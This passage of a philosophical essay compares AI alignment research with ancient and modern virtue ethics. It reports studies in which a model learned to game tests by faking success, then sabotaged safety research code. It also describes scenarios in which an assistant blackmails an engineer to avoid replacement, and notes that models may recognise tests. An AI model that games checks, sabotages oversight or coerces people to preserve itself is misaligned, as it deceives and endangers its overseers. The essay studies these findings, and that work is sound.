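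This makes some sense because training favours the simplest rule that fits the examples. "Give harmful advice" is simpler than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", which adds a boundary that purely medical examples do not show. As before, the examples leave open what the model should do outside medicine, so its existing structure, acquired from very broad text, determines what it does there.

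In an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for example by making a test program report success without solving the problem. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research software it was asked to work on. Ordinary safety training on conversations was too narrow to correct this fully. The model then behaved well in conversations, but much of the bad conduct persisted when it was carrying out tasks.

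But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it cheated just as much, while its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the computer security class, giving the act a different meaning changed how training on it affected the model's other behaviour.

### One fault and the others

These results resemble Aristotle's reciprocity of the virtues, the claim that a person cannot fully have one virtue without having the others. A model that learned to deceive programmers also became callous towards a bored stranger. The comparison is an inference, since the experiments were not designed to test Aristotle's claim, and it holds only in part.

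The thesis fits these results fairly well in one respect. It implies that someone who lacks honesty has no other virtue fully, though they may still behave well most of the time. A model that gives decent answers to 80 per cent of questions and alarming answers to the rest resembles such a person. The educational control also fits, because the apparent motive mattered, as it did with Seneca's vulture at the sickbed. Whether training on the same insecure code led to wider harm depended on what the assistant appeared to be doing for the user.

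The comparison fails in other respects. McDowell's claim that kindness requires fairness is about what kindness is, and it could be true even if training a person to be unfair had no effect on how kindly they usually behaved. The experiments show how a certain kind of training affects certain models. Their results could have been different, and in some conditions they were. Soligo and colleagues penalised changes outside medicine and produced a model that gave bad advice about medicine but not much else. It resembles Badhwar's courageous judge who is an unkind mother. A strict defender of reciprocity will answer that such a model has no virtue fully, since it would mislead a sick user. That may be right, but the model may still give sound advice about a tenancy agreement.

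Corrections, like faults, apparently spread from a small set of examples. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore most of the good behaviour that the narrow training had damaged. This is encouraging for defenders of local knowledge, who have always said that people can learn to be good from ordinary cases, one at a time. But it also suggests that the lessons are not independent, because each case seems to shift the model's general character a little. The same may be true of children, though no controlled study has established it.

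The experiments give anyone judging a model less reason to assume that its competence in one subject is separate from its competence in others. A developer who finds that an assistant cheats at programming has some reason to check its medical advice. The strength of that reason depends on the context in which the assistant learned to cheat, which a user will rarely know.

### Cases, rules and reasons

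If how a model generalizes from examples depends on what they seem to mean, it may help to tell the model what they mean. Developers have tried several ways to do this, and choosing between them raises the same question the Stoics debated about precepts and doctrines.

A collection of cases, such as Delphi's, captures exceptions that nobody would think to write down, but it leaves open which principle the cases illustrate. A specific rule leaves less open. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that describes the character it wants its models to have. The constitution acknowledges that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a user to argue away, but it also warns that a rule can teach the wrong lesson. If a model is trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this does the person no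 good, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. As with the insecure code, the worry is that narrow training could change the model's broader character, although here the developers intended the narrow lesson.

At the other extreme, a developer can supply one broad principle. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models partly on feedback based on a single instruction, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became fairly harmless and expressed no interest in things like gaining power, although the principle did not mention power. More detailed lists of principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. Aristo would have expected the single principle to work, and Seneca would have expected the detailed lists to help. But the experiment does not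 vindicate Aristo, because such a short principle can achieve this much only in a model that has already learned a great deal about what is bad for humanity from millions of books.

The 2026 constitution mostly explains its values and relies on the model's judgement to apply them. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties, for cases where a mistake would be too harmful. An explanation should help the model with new cases, much as knowing why eating meat is wrong would have spared Eleanor her call about the omelette.

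*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes attempts to stop models from misbehaving in invented scenarios, such as one in which an assistant can avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer. Training on examples of the assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the assistant also considered its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Training on different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked about as well. Because these conversations are less like the test, this result is better evidence that what the model learned will carry over to new situations.

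A company's tests of its own models on a few invented scenarios are limited evidence, especially as models may recognise that they are being tested. The rewritten examples also contained more text about ethics than the originals, so the explanations may have helped partly by adding material. Another experiment better separates the effect of explanations from the effect of examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues first trained models on documents that discuss the values an assistant should have, and then on examples of behaviour. In one test, two models were trained on the same examples, which only expressed preferences about cheese. One model's documents explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by loyalty to American products. Each model then applied the explanation from its documents to subjects other than cheese.

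The cheese examples were compatible with both values, and with countless others, so studying them more carefully could not have revealed which was intended. This clearly supports the view that cases alone are not enough. It gives less support to the view that a judge must grasp the whole system, because the models lacked only one sentence of explanation. Li and colleagues also found that explaining the values behind rules improved how well good behaviour carried over to new situations, and that specific guidance worked better than general guidance. These findings fit Cleanthes's view, that precepts are useful but feeble without the doctrines behind them, better than Aristo's.

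Nobody has given any of these models a complete moral theory. Anthropic's constitution does not offer one and treats ethics as an open field of inquiry. It calls for the model to be honest and considerate in the way a decent person is, and most decent people have no complete theory either. The developers can only test the model in situations they have thought of, so their tests cannot settle whether this approach will be enough in situations unlike any of those.
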